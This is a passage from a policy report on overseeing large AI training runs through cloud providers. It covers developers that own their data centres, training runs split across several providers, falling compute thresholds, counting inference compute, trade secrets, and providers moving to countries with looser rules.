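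California requires developers above its threshold to disclose safety information and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law is similar. Neither law includes the customer checks that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed on the operators of large clusters.

Apart from export controls, the laws in force rely on developers to report their own training runs. An honest developer knows more about its training run than a cloud provider could infer, so it makes sense to ask the developer first. But a regulator that suspects a false report has no regular source of data from cloud providers to check it against. The 2024 scheme would supply that data, which may be its most useful feature.

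### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud providers are a poor check on AI training when the developer and the provider are the same company, because no outside company has separate billing records. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 20 per cent of its data centre for training and 80 per cent for inference, but is using the whole site for one large training run.

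Heim and colleagues include these developers in their scheme but accept that such developers have strong reasons to report falsely. They suggest whistleblower protection, direct inspections and rules to keep a developer's computing business independent of its AI business. Similar problems arise when a cloud company owns a large stake in a developer.

Rahman points out that frontier data centres are too large to hide, because satellites can see them and they draw so much power. Their owners might still conceal what they use them for. Inspectors would need readings that the owners could not alter, so the unfinished work on secure chips and outside probes matters most for the companies that train the largest models.

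### Runs spread over several providers

A developer might also divide a training run between providers so that no single provider sees enough computing to report, a tactic known in banking as "structuring". In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult for frontier models. Each new generation tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold were set just above existing models, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with large clusters. They also suggested that providers monitor the rate of use as well as the total, which could reveal a customer on course to cross the threshold elsewhere.

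That reply has become weaker. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that training methods that need less communication between sites make such division significantly more feasible, though it describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain. Rahman's simulations also suggest that developers could do more with scattered hardware than existing proposals allow for. He recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, tracking chips, examining financial records and encouraging whistleblowers.

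Cloud providers could share information about their customers, but competition law may restrict what they can share. Egan and Heim want the US authorities to publish guidance, as they did for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. Providers could use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. This would work only if the customer used a recognisable identity with both providers, so it depends on the quality of the identity checks described earlier.

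### Better algorithms and computing after training

Thresholds become less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026, above the EU threshold but below California's. Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly and lowering it if necessary, or raising it if society becomes better at managing the risks. But a lower threshold would cover more companies, and eventually the scheme would lose the advantage of having few companies to oversee.

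Threshold rules are better suited to spotting the first developer to reach a new ability than the many that follow. If that developer publishes its model's weights, others can use the model without repeating the training. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that highly capable open models make this kind of oversight partly obsolete, because people can run them without depending on a handful of cloud companies.

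Developers also increasingly improve results by giving a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests counting all the computing used to develop and deploy a model, and requiring cloud providers to report unusually heavy use by customers without authorisation. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data as well as initial training, but not ordinary use after release. The paper mistakenly reads the Act as counting only initial training.

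The same paper acknowledges that counting inference would be more intrusive, because the provider would have to learn something about what the computing was for. It would also involve far more customers. *Beyond Training* contrasts a few long training contracts with enormous numbers of small requests, many sent automatically by other software. Checking individual requests could expose what people asked a model, whereas the size of a training run reveals little about anyone's private life.

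The technical distinction between training and inference may also fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classifiers work only while the two look different at the hardware level. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model, the system repeatedly produces answers and updates its weights according to how good they were. This involves a great deal of inference, so a regulator would have to decide how much of the job counted as training.

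### Trade secrets and competing providers

Developers may not want anyone to know how long they train a model or on how many chips. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already have this information and do not need code, data or model weights to use it. They also want clear rules about who may see it and for what purpose. Their argument works well for billing records but is less convincing for detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its weights and text from its users. A probe that an inspector installs to recognise training might collect more than the inspector needs.

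Confidential computing is a possible solution. It uses chips that can keep data hidden from the provider's staff. These chips might also be used to prove a fact about a job, such as whether it used a particular set of training data, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use.

Competition complicates oversight by cloud providers, because the largest ones also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. A provider that asked a rival why it wanted 50,000 chips would learn commercially valuable information, and could delay the rival's work by treating it as suspicious. Standard questions and a right of appeal would help. Independent auditors could also take over the task. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit auditors for export controls, though no such system exists yet. Smaller providers might still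 struggle with the cost, which could leave even more of the market to the largest companies.

### Moving to countries with fewer rules

A country with strict rules may lose business to one with looser rules, since customers can rent chips almost anywhere. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them owned by American technology companies. They thought even a purely American scheme would therefore have considerable reach at first. Over time, customers that valued privacy might choose foreign providers, and the United States would then see less of their activity.

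They therefore proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. Heim and colleagues also discuss a "club" whose members would get advanced chips only if they supervised their cloud providers. They recognise that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead. The Diffusion Rule took a similar approach by imposing security conditions, and allies complained about it before it took effect.

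Privacy law is another obstacle, because an American provider that reported a German customer to the US government could face the kind of conflict described in the Frankfurt example. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with the United States under an agreement. A German regulator might accept this arrangement more readily, but it would do little to stop a training run that the customer's government wanted to go ahead.
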